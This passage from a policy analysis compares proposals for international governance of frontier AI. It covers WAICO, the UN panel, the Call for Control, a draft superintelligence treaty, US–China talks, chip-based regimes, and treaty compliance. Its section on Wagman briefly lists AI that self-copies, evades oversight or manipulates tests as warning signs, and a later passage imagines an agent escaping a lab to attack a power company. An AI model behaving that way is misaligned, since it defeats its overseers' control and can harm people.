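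Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If every developer stopped at the same time, countries whose companies already had powerful models could keep using them, while other countries would lose the chance to catch up. Pakistan has long objected to a similar arrangement in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never joined. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them.

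Several governments cared more about getting the technology. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed the UN's Global Dialogue and a proposed fund to build up poorer countries' abilities. It is the world's largest producer of cobalt, and it pointed out that AI depends on such minerals. South Africa also mentioned its minerals when it asked for an African role in writing the rules. These minerals give the two African countries some bargaining power, although withholding them would hurt their own export earnings first.

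Other governments were wary of control itself. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivering his president's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI before it causes harm. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models in line with its priorities. A body open to all these governments would start without agreement that frontier AI needs strict rules. Pakistan's position suggests the most likely bargain, in which poorer states accept limits on frontier AI in return for a guaranteed share of less advanced AI.

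### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN already has two AI bodies with a worldwide remit. The General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325 in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve as individuals. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Each year they give governments a summary of the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, without telling them what to do. They cannot enter a laboratory or demand data from a company. They provide a common set of facts, such as estimates of American and Chinese compute.

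The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society. Its two chairs wrote a summary after the first session in July, but the Dialogue adopts no rules.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that neither body can lead to binding regulation, and he describes the UN as "in tatters". He is right about their present powers, but a scientific panel can prepare the ground for a treaty. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention in 1992. A similar four-year process would be very slow for frontier AI, though quick for a treaty.

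### WAICO

China also makes the argument about representation. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, says that developing countries are seriously under-represented in AI governance and that it is badly fragmented. China's answer is WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025.

Twenty-nine states signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026: China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve other Asian states (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to the Chinese state broadcaster (央视新闻, 2026, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*). The total had reached 38 by mid-August.

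According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO is limited to civilian AI. Its purposes include widening access to the technology, matching countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, supporting open-source development, aligning national rules and technical standards, and promoting safe and trustworthy AI. But none of the functions he lists would let it test models, require incident reports, check compliance with limits or punish breaches. Of the five tasks of a frontier safety body, it could contribute only to setting standards.

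The Chinese government does not present the World AI Cooperation Organization as a regulator either. Joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development, according to the Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026). The organization's priority is capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. That should please the governments that asked the UN for technology, and it means membership demands little of China as well.

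All members sit on a Council, which decides by consensus. If consensus fails, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting, and two thirds of all members must be present. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could pass a proposal against the objection of China, which has one vote.

Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, uses for its own members. The Council may adjust a country's contribution for its wealth. It may also accept money from international organisations, companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Chinese companies could therefore become large donors.

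The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature, the 全国人民代表大会常务委员会 (2026), decided to ratify, making China the first state to do so. On 9 November China's foreign ministry was still describing the organisation as in preparation, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The low threshold lets WAICO start early, but Magliveras points out that if only three states had ratified when it opened, two of them would make a quorum, and the world organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

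### Whether WAICO is universal or Chinese-led

In June 2026, a month before the signing, researchers mostly based at Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to place WAICO among the existing bodies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI governance instruments from their public documents. They rated how widely each one opens its membership, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. They also rated how much weight it gives to each of several principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these ratings into an index:

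orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

An instrument could score from −2, if it cared only about rights and safety, to +3. A further score, from 0 to 5, gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Six of the fifteen results show the pattern:

| Instrument | Breadth of membership | Orientation | Machinery in place |
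|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and the 2023 initiative combined open membership, no values test and an agenda centred on development. Neither was a working organisation. The initiative is a Chinese declaration, which WAICO is meant to turn into an organisation. Guey and colleagues expect WAICO to serve mainly as a place where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums.

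The gap they found is narrower than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and scores only half a point below the Chinese initiative, so raising a single rating by one step would close the gap. They did not test whether other coders would give the same ratings. The index also treats safety and development as opposites, so a body that cared a great deal about both would score the same as one that cared about neither. The index therefore can't identify a body that cares about both, which is the most interesting case for anyone designing a universal safety body.

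The paper scored WAICO from founding statements, before it had a treaty, and the July agreement has made part of the result out of date. WAICO now has a charter, voting rules, a defined membership and provision for a secretariat, so its score for machinery would rise from 1 to about 4 once the agreement takes effect. The paper also made three predictions that can now be checked. As predicted, most signatories are developing countries, and the agreement sets no political condition for joining, although the Council must approve each application. The paper's third prediction was little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 mostly by rich democracies. This has largely held, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

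WAICO's admission rules are therefore universal. Whether it is Chinese-led depends on the same test as for a US-led body, which is whether the founder has the deciding say. China founded WAICO, hosts it and ratified first, but the voting rules don't give it the deciding say. China's influence would have to come from money, staff, the choice of projects and the gratitude of members that receive its technology. The United States has long had this kind of influence in bodies where it has one vote among many. The first sign of how independent WAICO is will be a Council vote on something China dislikes, and there may be few such votes while WAICO's work is limited to sharing benefits.

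Magliveras doubts that the EU would join a body like this, because it already has its own binding AI law. He also says WAICO might write its own rules and bring them to the UN. Because any state could have joined WAICO, its members could present those rules as the world's view even if hardly any Western government had taken part.

### The Call for Control

In September a group of governments asked for a body with safety as its main purpose. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal on 21 September. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

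- Companies should adopt open safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

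Crossing the threshold would require states to meet. Governments might agree in advance, for example, to meet if a model could carry out a major cyberattack without human help. Once a tester found such a model, no government would need to persuade the others to meet. The Call does not say what the meeting could decide.

Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed at the launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, but neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

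Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Call and the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at WAICO's launch in Shanghai and signed the Call two months later. Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. These governments evidently see no need to choose between Chinese technology and European-drafted safety rules. The Call makes that easier by stating that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, which partly addresses Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping.

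The signatories agreed only to "explore" the institution, and left open who would join, how it would vote and who would pay. Most of the laboratories it would have to check are in other countries. The signatories do have some leverage over the companies, because the EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells in the EU, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They could use this leverage to help enforce standards and testing in European markets, but not to find out whether an American or Chinese laboratory was keeping to a limit on training.

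### Objections and replies

Critics of universal bodies say they are too slow, and the UN's record on AI supports them. Governments agreed in September 2024 to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but the Dialogue, a forum for discussion, first met almost 22 months later. WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, partly because it requires so little of its members. Ryan's answer is for the General Assembly to open a process on verifying frontier AI "before the next major leap in capability", with the most exposed states central to setting the standards for testing and reporting. Given how often new models appear, diplomats could easily miss that deadline. A better reply is that a US-led coalition would not obviously be faster, because the United States has so far refused to found one.

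The objection that open membership dilutes the rules has stronger theoretical support. In the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, six states that start together settle on a looser rule than the same six would if admitted in stages. One possible reply, based on Ryan's point about shared danger, is that a strict rule covering only some laboratories may protect people less than a weaker rule covering all of them.

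Suppose that five laboratories build frontier AI, three of them in coalition countries, and that a serious accident at any one would harm everyone. Without rules, each has a 10 per cent chance of such an accident in a given year. Strict rules cut the chance to 1 per cent and weak rules cut it to 4 per cent. If only the coalition's three laboratories follow strict rules, the chance of at least one accident is

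1 − 0.99³ × 0.90² ≈ 21 per cent.

If all five follow the weak rules, it is

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18 per cent.

The weak universal rule does slightly better because almost all the danger under the coalition comes from the two laboratories outside it. The result depends on the numbers, which are only an illustration. The coalition would do better if the weak rule left each laboratory with a chance of 5 per cent, or if the outside laboratories voluntarily took good precautions. The weak rule also has to bind all five laboratories in practice, so a universal body that the United States or China ignored would lose this advantage.

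Sharing knowledge with every state is riskier than sharing it with a few. Adan and colleagues' warning that some testing methods could help a competitor applies more strongly here, and a detailed test result can also show a criminal which model to attack. A universal body could avoid much of this risk by leaving the sensitive work to national institutes, which would run the tests by an agreed method and report only whether a model had crossed the threshold. Other states would then have to trust the institute that did the testing, which brings back the problem of verification. Warnings about incidents are easier to share if the developer has time to fix the fault before nearly 200 governments hear of it.

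Ryan himself raises the hardest precedent for his case. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, and a decade of negotiation collapsed. He takes this as a reason to invest in better verification methods and to start early. The American objections give his reply some support, because Washington said that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets, and better methods could reduce both problems. They would not help if a government did not want inspectors at all.

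The 2001 talks worked by consensus, which in effect gave every state a veto. Majority voting removes that veto, but in a body of 193 members that decided by two thirds, 129 states could adopt limits that fell almost entirely on American and Chinese laboratories. Neither government would have much reason to join on those terms, and under an agreement like WAICO's, a member that lost a vote could leave with a year's notice.

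The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer eased a similar conflict by requiring separate majorities among richer and poorer states. An AI body could likewise require one majority among the states that build frontier AI and another among the rest. Poorer states could then block a pause that amounted to gatekeeping. But if only the United States and China counted as frontier states, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto.

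## Designs in between: a US–China core, or several bodies with separate tasks

If the United States and China would each need a veto in any body that could limit frontier AI, the two could start by themselves. They would agree on limits, learn to verify each other's compliance, and admit other states once the arrangement worked. Another compromise would divide the work between two bodies, with a small group of close allies handling secrets and a much larger membership handling inspection.

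### Why begin with two states

The United States and China have jurisdiction over about nine tenths of the computing power that the UN's scientific panel counted, so an agreement between them would cover most of what a treaty among 193 states could cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The two governments could use that time to bring in the remaining states.

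Two members can also change their rules faster than twenty, which matters because AI changes every few months. If a rule changes only when every member consents, and each member independently consents to nine proposals out of ten, two members would adopt 81 per cent of proposals, five members 59 per cent and ten members 35 per cent. Governments influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but a body that decides by consensus does slow down as it grows.

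Another argument for a US–China core is that it is the only one of these designs that both governments have taken a step towards. The White House rejects a universal body and has not offered to found a US-led one, but it has agreed to talk to China about AI.

The theory of gradual admission supports this plan less than it supports Amodei's coalition, because the theory depends on founders who want strict rules. The United States and China would be the founders because they are powerful. They are rivals who distrust each other, so they may settle on a weak rule, and other states would then be joining a weak regime.

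### The draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They want governments to prevent its development, potentially for decades, until researchers can show that it would be safe.

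The draft mainly limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller ones without permission. The ban would restrict developers immediately, because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft also forbids research that would make AI more capable, since better methods let a developer do more with the same chips.

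Scher and colleagues want every state to join, but they would give the power to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would work under the council, led by a Director-General with a four-year term, renewable once.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Policy, budget and choice of Director-General | The Council, by consensus |
| A medium-sized training run in any member country | American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom can refuse |
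| An urgent change to a limit | The Director-General, for thirty days; after that the Council must approve it |
| A surprise inspection of a suspected site | Any member may request one; the Council must agree by consensus |
| An amendment to the treaty | The Council, by consensus; other members may make suggestions |
| Who pays the regular budget | The members of the Council |

With only two members on the Council, consensus gives each a veto. The United States and China could together order an inspection in Brazil or France against that country's wishes, but each could block an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's executive council vote to stop it. The Council also decides whether a country has broken the treaty, so neither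 the United States nor China could be found in violation without its own vote.

Scher and colleagues partly fill this gap with spying. The United States and China would each check on the other independently, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. In practice the Council would govern the other members, while its two founders would restrain each other through surveillance and threats, much as they do now. The Council would be closer to a Security Council made up of only two permanent members than to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the comparison made in the commentary. That board has 35 members, and none of them has a veto.

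The vetoes would also make it hard to keep the limits up to date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, two years after the treaty began, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow models as capable as those that took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The research ban is meant to slow this. If it worked only partly, the Council would have to keep lowering the limit, and either government could veto that.

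### What other states would gain and lose

Other members would pay nothing towards the regular budget. They could keep using today's AI, and the founders might offer them security and access to computing facilities for permitted work. Any of them could complain about another member, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council could invite selected states to its debates, and all members would meet every three years to review the treaty. The non-founding members' largest gain would be protection from a superintelligence built in California or Beijing, a danger they currently have no control over.

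In return, they would have to use monitored facilities to house any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about half a million dollars in 2025. A university in Lagos or Toronto that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need approval from both the United States and China. Any amendment the two founders agreed on would bind every member. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them unusable.

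The treaty would also affect states that stayed out. Members would deny them chips, and the draft's twelfth article allows any member to act against a state or group, inside or outside the treaty, that is heading towards superintelligence. Members can go as far as sabotaging its work by cyberattack, seizing its chips or launching air strikes. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort and require the Council to review each use of it. But because the Council decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the attacker agreed.

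Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty, so they also sketch stages leading up to it. The two presidents would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The next steps would be secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of very large training runs. Other countries could join the reporting. The two countries would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that. Scher and colleagues offer this as one possible path, without recommending it.

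### Plan A, and a pact without trust

*AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the American research group AI Futures, also starts with an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but it handles knowledge in the opposite way. The group, which earlier produced the scenario *AI 2027*, presents its recommended policy, "Plan A", as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The group chose 2029 to make the story concrete and would like a deal sooner.

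In the story, all AI research becomes public, so governments can see what every laboratory is doing. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together. The story also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase is modelled on nuclear deterrence and implies that each side could destroy the other's computing facilities if the deal broke down.

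Plan A would offer other countries more than the draft treaty does. Their companies could reach the frontier, which partly answers Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping. But Plan A would also make cheating easier, because it would publish better training methods, which reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. Scher and colleagues want to stop research on such methods for that reason. Whether publishing them is wise depends largely on how completely governments can track chips. If governments can find nearly all of them, openness helps everyone see what the others are doing, but if many stay hidden, it mostly helps whoever owns those chips.

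Both plans require governments that distrust each other to give something up. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they can do so without trust. Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, expects no early agreement between the two on privacy, surveillance, censorship or military use, but argues that neither benefits from losing control of an AI that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in development would slow or stop when the signs appear. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and an unusual jump in the use of chips.

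Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and expensive enough, that complying makes sense. A simple calculation shows what this demands. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and q the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

q × L > (1 − q) × G, which means q > G ÷ (G + L).

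If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from successful cheating, a chance of detection above 25 per cent is enough to deter it. But if a secret lead in superintelligence is worth nine times as much as any sanction could take away, the chance must exceed 90 per cent, which would be hard for inspectors or spies to achieve. This is a good reason to set the warning signs early, as Wagman proposes. While superintelligence is still far away, a short secret lead is worth less, so moderate checks may be enough, but they probably would not be once superintelligence is close.

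### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to much less than any of these plans requires. The White House released its fact sheet on the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. Earlier on the 25th, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. That description still largely fits, because each government issued its own text.

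ChinaTechNews quotes the American and Chinese versions, which both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither the State Council nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) adopted the term. Without a shared name for the subject, the two sides still have work to do before they can agree on harder definitions.

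The hardest of these is "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that before the summit, American officials proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Such a system might cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California and breaks into a Chinese power company. It is less clear whether it would cover an escape the laboratory stopped in time, although a warning about a near miss could help the other side avoid the same mistake.

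The presidents went further in Shenzhen in November, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the commitment in two ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A missile-defence system that fires within seconds, without waiting for an officer, might break the first version but satisfy the second. Without an agreed text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version the presidents accepted.

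Bessent's remarks make it more likely that the presidents agreed on something in Shenzhen, where BigGo Finance had reported a deal on "minimum guardrails". Reuters described an agreement on military use that included human involvement and other safeguards it did not list. Wagman had thought any early agreement on military use unlikely, so even a loose commitment is notable. In Lima in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither commitment limits what a laboratory may train.

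| Subject | What supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | A text from each government, September 2026 | Exact dates and agenda |
| Channel for incidents | A text from each government, September 2026 | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks on television, November 2026 | Whether it covers all military decisions or only major ones |
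| "Minimum guardrails" | A market-news report, partly supported by Bessent's remarks | Everything beyond military use |

Officials have already held at least one round of talks. In early September, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, with Bessent leading the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had discussed AI during their trade consultations. The governments then announced a dialogue, with its next exchange due by the end of November. It is unclear whether that session took place, and the Reuters story on Shenzhen does not mention one.

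The first US–China AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, is a reason for caution because the channel did not survive the change of American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the Americans staffed it. A senior National Security Council official and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, and the envoy's post disappeared too. Bessent's role gives the new talks more weight, but they could become just as dependent on one person. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who valued the summit mainly for creating working groups, which can keep meeting when the leaders are busy.

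Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel, which belongs to the second of the stages that Scher and colleagues describe. They have some of the content of a first-stage declaration but have not made the declaration. They have not agreed to exchange confidential reports or to give notice of large training runs. Washington is wary of global governance and for now treats the talks as an end in themselves, while the planners treat them as a beginning. Bessent told CNBC that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view can share warnings, but it will be reluctant to accept a limit that lets its rival catch up.

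### Would other states accept rules made by two?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for two rival powers drafting rules that other states then join. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts it was based on, and 191 states eventually joined. But the superpowers' original terms changed first, because states without nuclear weapons insisted in the negotiating committee on help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. An amendment to the treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

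The draft treaty on superintelligence is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because its ban applies equally to Washington, Beijing and everyone else. It is much less fair in how the rules would change. Two governments could rewrite every other member's obligations, and the other members could neither refuse the new terms nor leave without surrendering their computing facilities. Governments that want help building up their own AI, such as Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo, would receive less than the nuclear treaty promised its members. Nigeria and India, which told the UN in September that they would decide their own technological future, are even less likely to sign.

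Some countries have bargaining power. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, so Washington and Beijing could not track new chips without their help. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections by special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants, and they expect that states with this kind of influence may join the Council. But their draft sets no criteria for admission, so both founders would have to agree on each new member, which makes a seat for Taiwan hard to imagine.

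Each new seat would also bring another veto and slow the body down. The Council could avoid this by giving new members a vote but no veto, and by requiring a double majority, like the Montreal Protocol's, for any rule that binds other countries. Rules that restrict only American and Chinese laboratories could still pass with those two countries' votes alone. This would keep decisions fast where speed matters most and remove the worst objection to the draft.

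The content of the rules would matter as much as the voting. Most governments would probably welcome an agreement in which the United States and China restrained their own laboratories, even if no other country had a vote, because they would gain safety and give up little. They would resist one that let the two countries license everyone else's research and bomb those who disobeyed. A two-state core is therefore easiest to defend while its rules apply only to its own members, and it would need a wider body by the time they applied to other countries.

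### Dividing the tasks

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes building the wider body from the start. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) assigns the work to four institutions and uses access to advanced chips as the incentive to join each one.

| Institution | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Each state, for the companies on its territory | Requires notice of very large training runs, strong security and tests before release |
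| International AI Agency, like the IAEA | A wide membership, growing out of the network of AI safety institutes | Agrees safeguards, monitors them, and shares research and benefits |
| Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty | States that export or import advanced chips | Denies chips to states without certified rules |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Trains the frontier models |

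Domestic regulation would come first. A government would begin by requiring companies to give notice before a very large training run. Belfield sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level that the draft treaty bans. The government could later demand a risk assessment, audit data centres, and refuse permission to release a model that failed independent tests. A company that refused to cooperate could not assemble the chips for such a run.

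The International AI Agency would align these national systems and check that they worked, so that each government could trust that no other was allowing secret or careless training runs. Belfield gives it a double mandate like the IAEA's, which would suit the governments that care most about capacity-building. He would start with joint testing by the national institutes, followed by agreed safeguards and then trial inspections. But China does not belong to the network of institutes from which the agency would grow, so this body, though meant to be wide, would start with limited membership.

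The Secure Chips Agreement would bar states from importing the most advanced chips if the agency had not certified their regulation. The agency would judge and the exporting states would enforce, which is a sensible division of labour. The exporters have real power because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, far fewer than make most of the goods on the nuclear control lists. The agency, whose members include importers, would decide when the exporters may use that power.

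Belfield would have the allied partnership alone build frontier models. He expects training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if trends continue, too much for all but the richest companies and states. A shared project could pool the money and move the work into a few very secure facilities. He also thinks it would be more legitimate, safer and less adversarial than a project run by one government or a large technology company. The partnership would therefore take on the task that most requires secrecy and money, leaving the wide body the task that depends on access and credibility.

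All four institutions depend on compute. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less attractive if better methods reduced the need for enormous data centres, or if developers could spread training across many small ones. The draft treaty has the same weakness, so it also restricts research.

### An allied project under shared inspection

Under Belfield's plan, China would accept inspectors from an agency while the United States and its allies, who control the best chips, build the most powerful models together. Beijing might reasonably suspect that the inspections were meant to keep it behind, and the offer of chips would not necessarily overcome that suspicion. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the chips Washington still allows it to buy, because it is trying to build its own.

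A club of countries can run a project together under wider inspection. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, for example, agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco. They keep the design of its centrifuges secret, but IAEA inspectors visit its plants and confirm that no uranium is missing. An allied AI project could similarly let inspectors check the size of each training run, the security of the site and whether a model had passed its tests, without showing them the model's code or weights.

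Urenco, however, sells fuel for power stations, and its owners were not using it to race the Soviet Union. The IAEA, with its wide membership, could coexist with the nuclear arms race because it had no part in checking American or Soviet warheads, which the two governments dealt with in separate treaties. A frontier AI agency that exempted the allied project in the same way would miss the main risk, because the most dangerous models would be inside that project. Other states would also ask why they should submit to checks that the leaders had escaped.

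The two could therefore coexist only if the allied project accepted the same inspections as everyone else, including by inspectors from countries it regards as rivals. It would also help if the project promised to stop at the same warning signs as Chinese laboratories. The project would then be more a shared laboratory than a race project, and the United States would give up part of the lead that makes it attractive to Washington.

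Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase, after a pilot, several rounds of investment and the absorption of the remaining allied efforts. That order would let the allies build trust among themselves before negotiating with anyone else, but it would also give China years to watch the project grow and to build a rival. If Washington and Beijing instead agreed on warning signs and inspections before any allied project expanded, China would have much less incentive to build a rival, but the allied project would depend on the slowest and most fragile negotiation.

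## Compliance: how well members have kept the rules

An agreement on frontier AI will achieve little if its members break it, whoever leads it. Earlier regimes provide plenty of evidence about when governments keep their promises, but their records are hard to compare because a regime that requires very little can have a high compliance rate.

### Why a high compliance rate can mislead

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law found that states usually kept their treaties, even though hardly anyone punished breaches. Abram and Antonia Chayes, the best known of them, blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or sudden changes in the economy. They concluded that technical help, openness and patient consultation would do more than penalties to improve compliance.

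Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She hears equally few mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their commitments, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so high compliance may only mean that the commitments were easy to keep.

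Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A rough formula shows why depth matters as much as compliance:

change in behaviour = number of members × depth × share of the required change that members carry out.

A higher compliance rate does not mean that an agreement achieves more. Suppose companies in each country would otherwise release 100 untested AI models a year. If a club of ten countries requires each member to cut this number by 10, and members carry out 95 per cent of the cut, there are 95 fewer untested models. If a treaty among fifty countries requires a cut of 30 each, and members carry out only 80 per cent of it, there are 1,200 fewer. The treaty also achieves more per member, with a cut of 24 against 9.5. But if the club required a cut of 60 each and the treaty a cut of 5,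 the club would achieve more at the same compliance rates, with 570 fewer untested models against 200.

Treaties that demand larger changes also need heavier penalties. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, a cut of 5 per cent holds if the other side would stop cooperating for two periods after any cheating. A cut of about 37 per cent holds only if the other side would stop for good, and no threat of this kind can support a larger cut. By this reasoning, a rule that laboratories must publish their safety plans would need little enforcement, but a long pause in training would need much more.

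The record of arms control up to the 1980s fits the argument fairly well. SALT II, the American–Soviet agreement of 1979 on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides were planning anyway. Downs and colleagues admit that some later agreements, such as the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, were deep and had no penalties. They suspect that the change in the Soviet political system explains this, but that is less convincing for the 1987 treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up. Rivals can evidently keep a deep agreement when both want what it offers.

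Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime might admit only states that will seldom need to break its rules, so that members can set stricter rules and enforce them. They leave open whether governments have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

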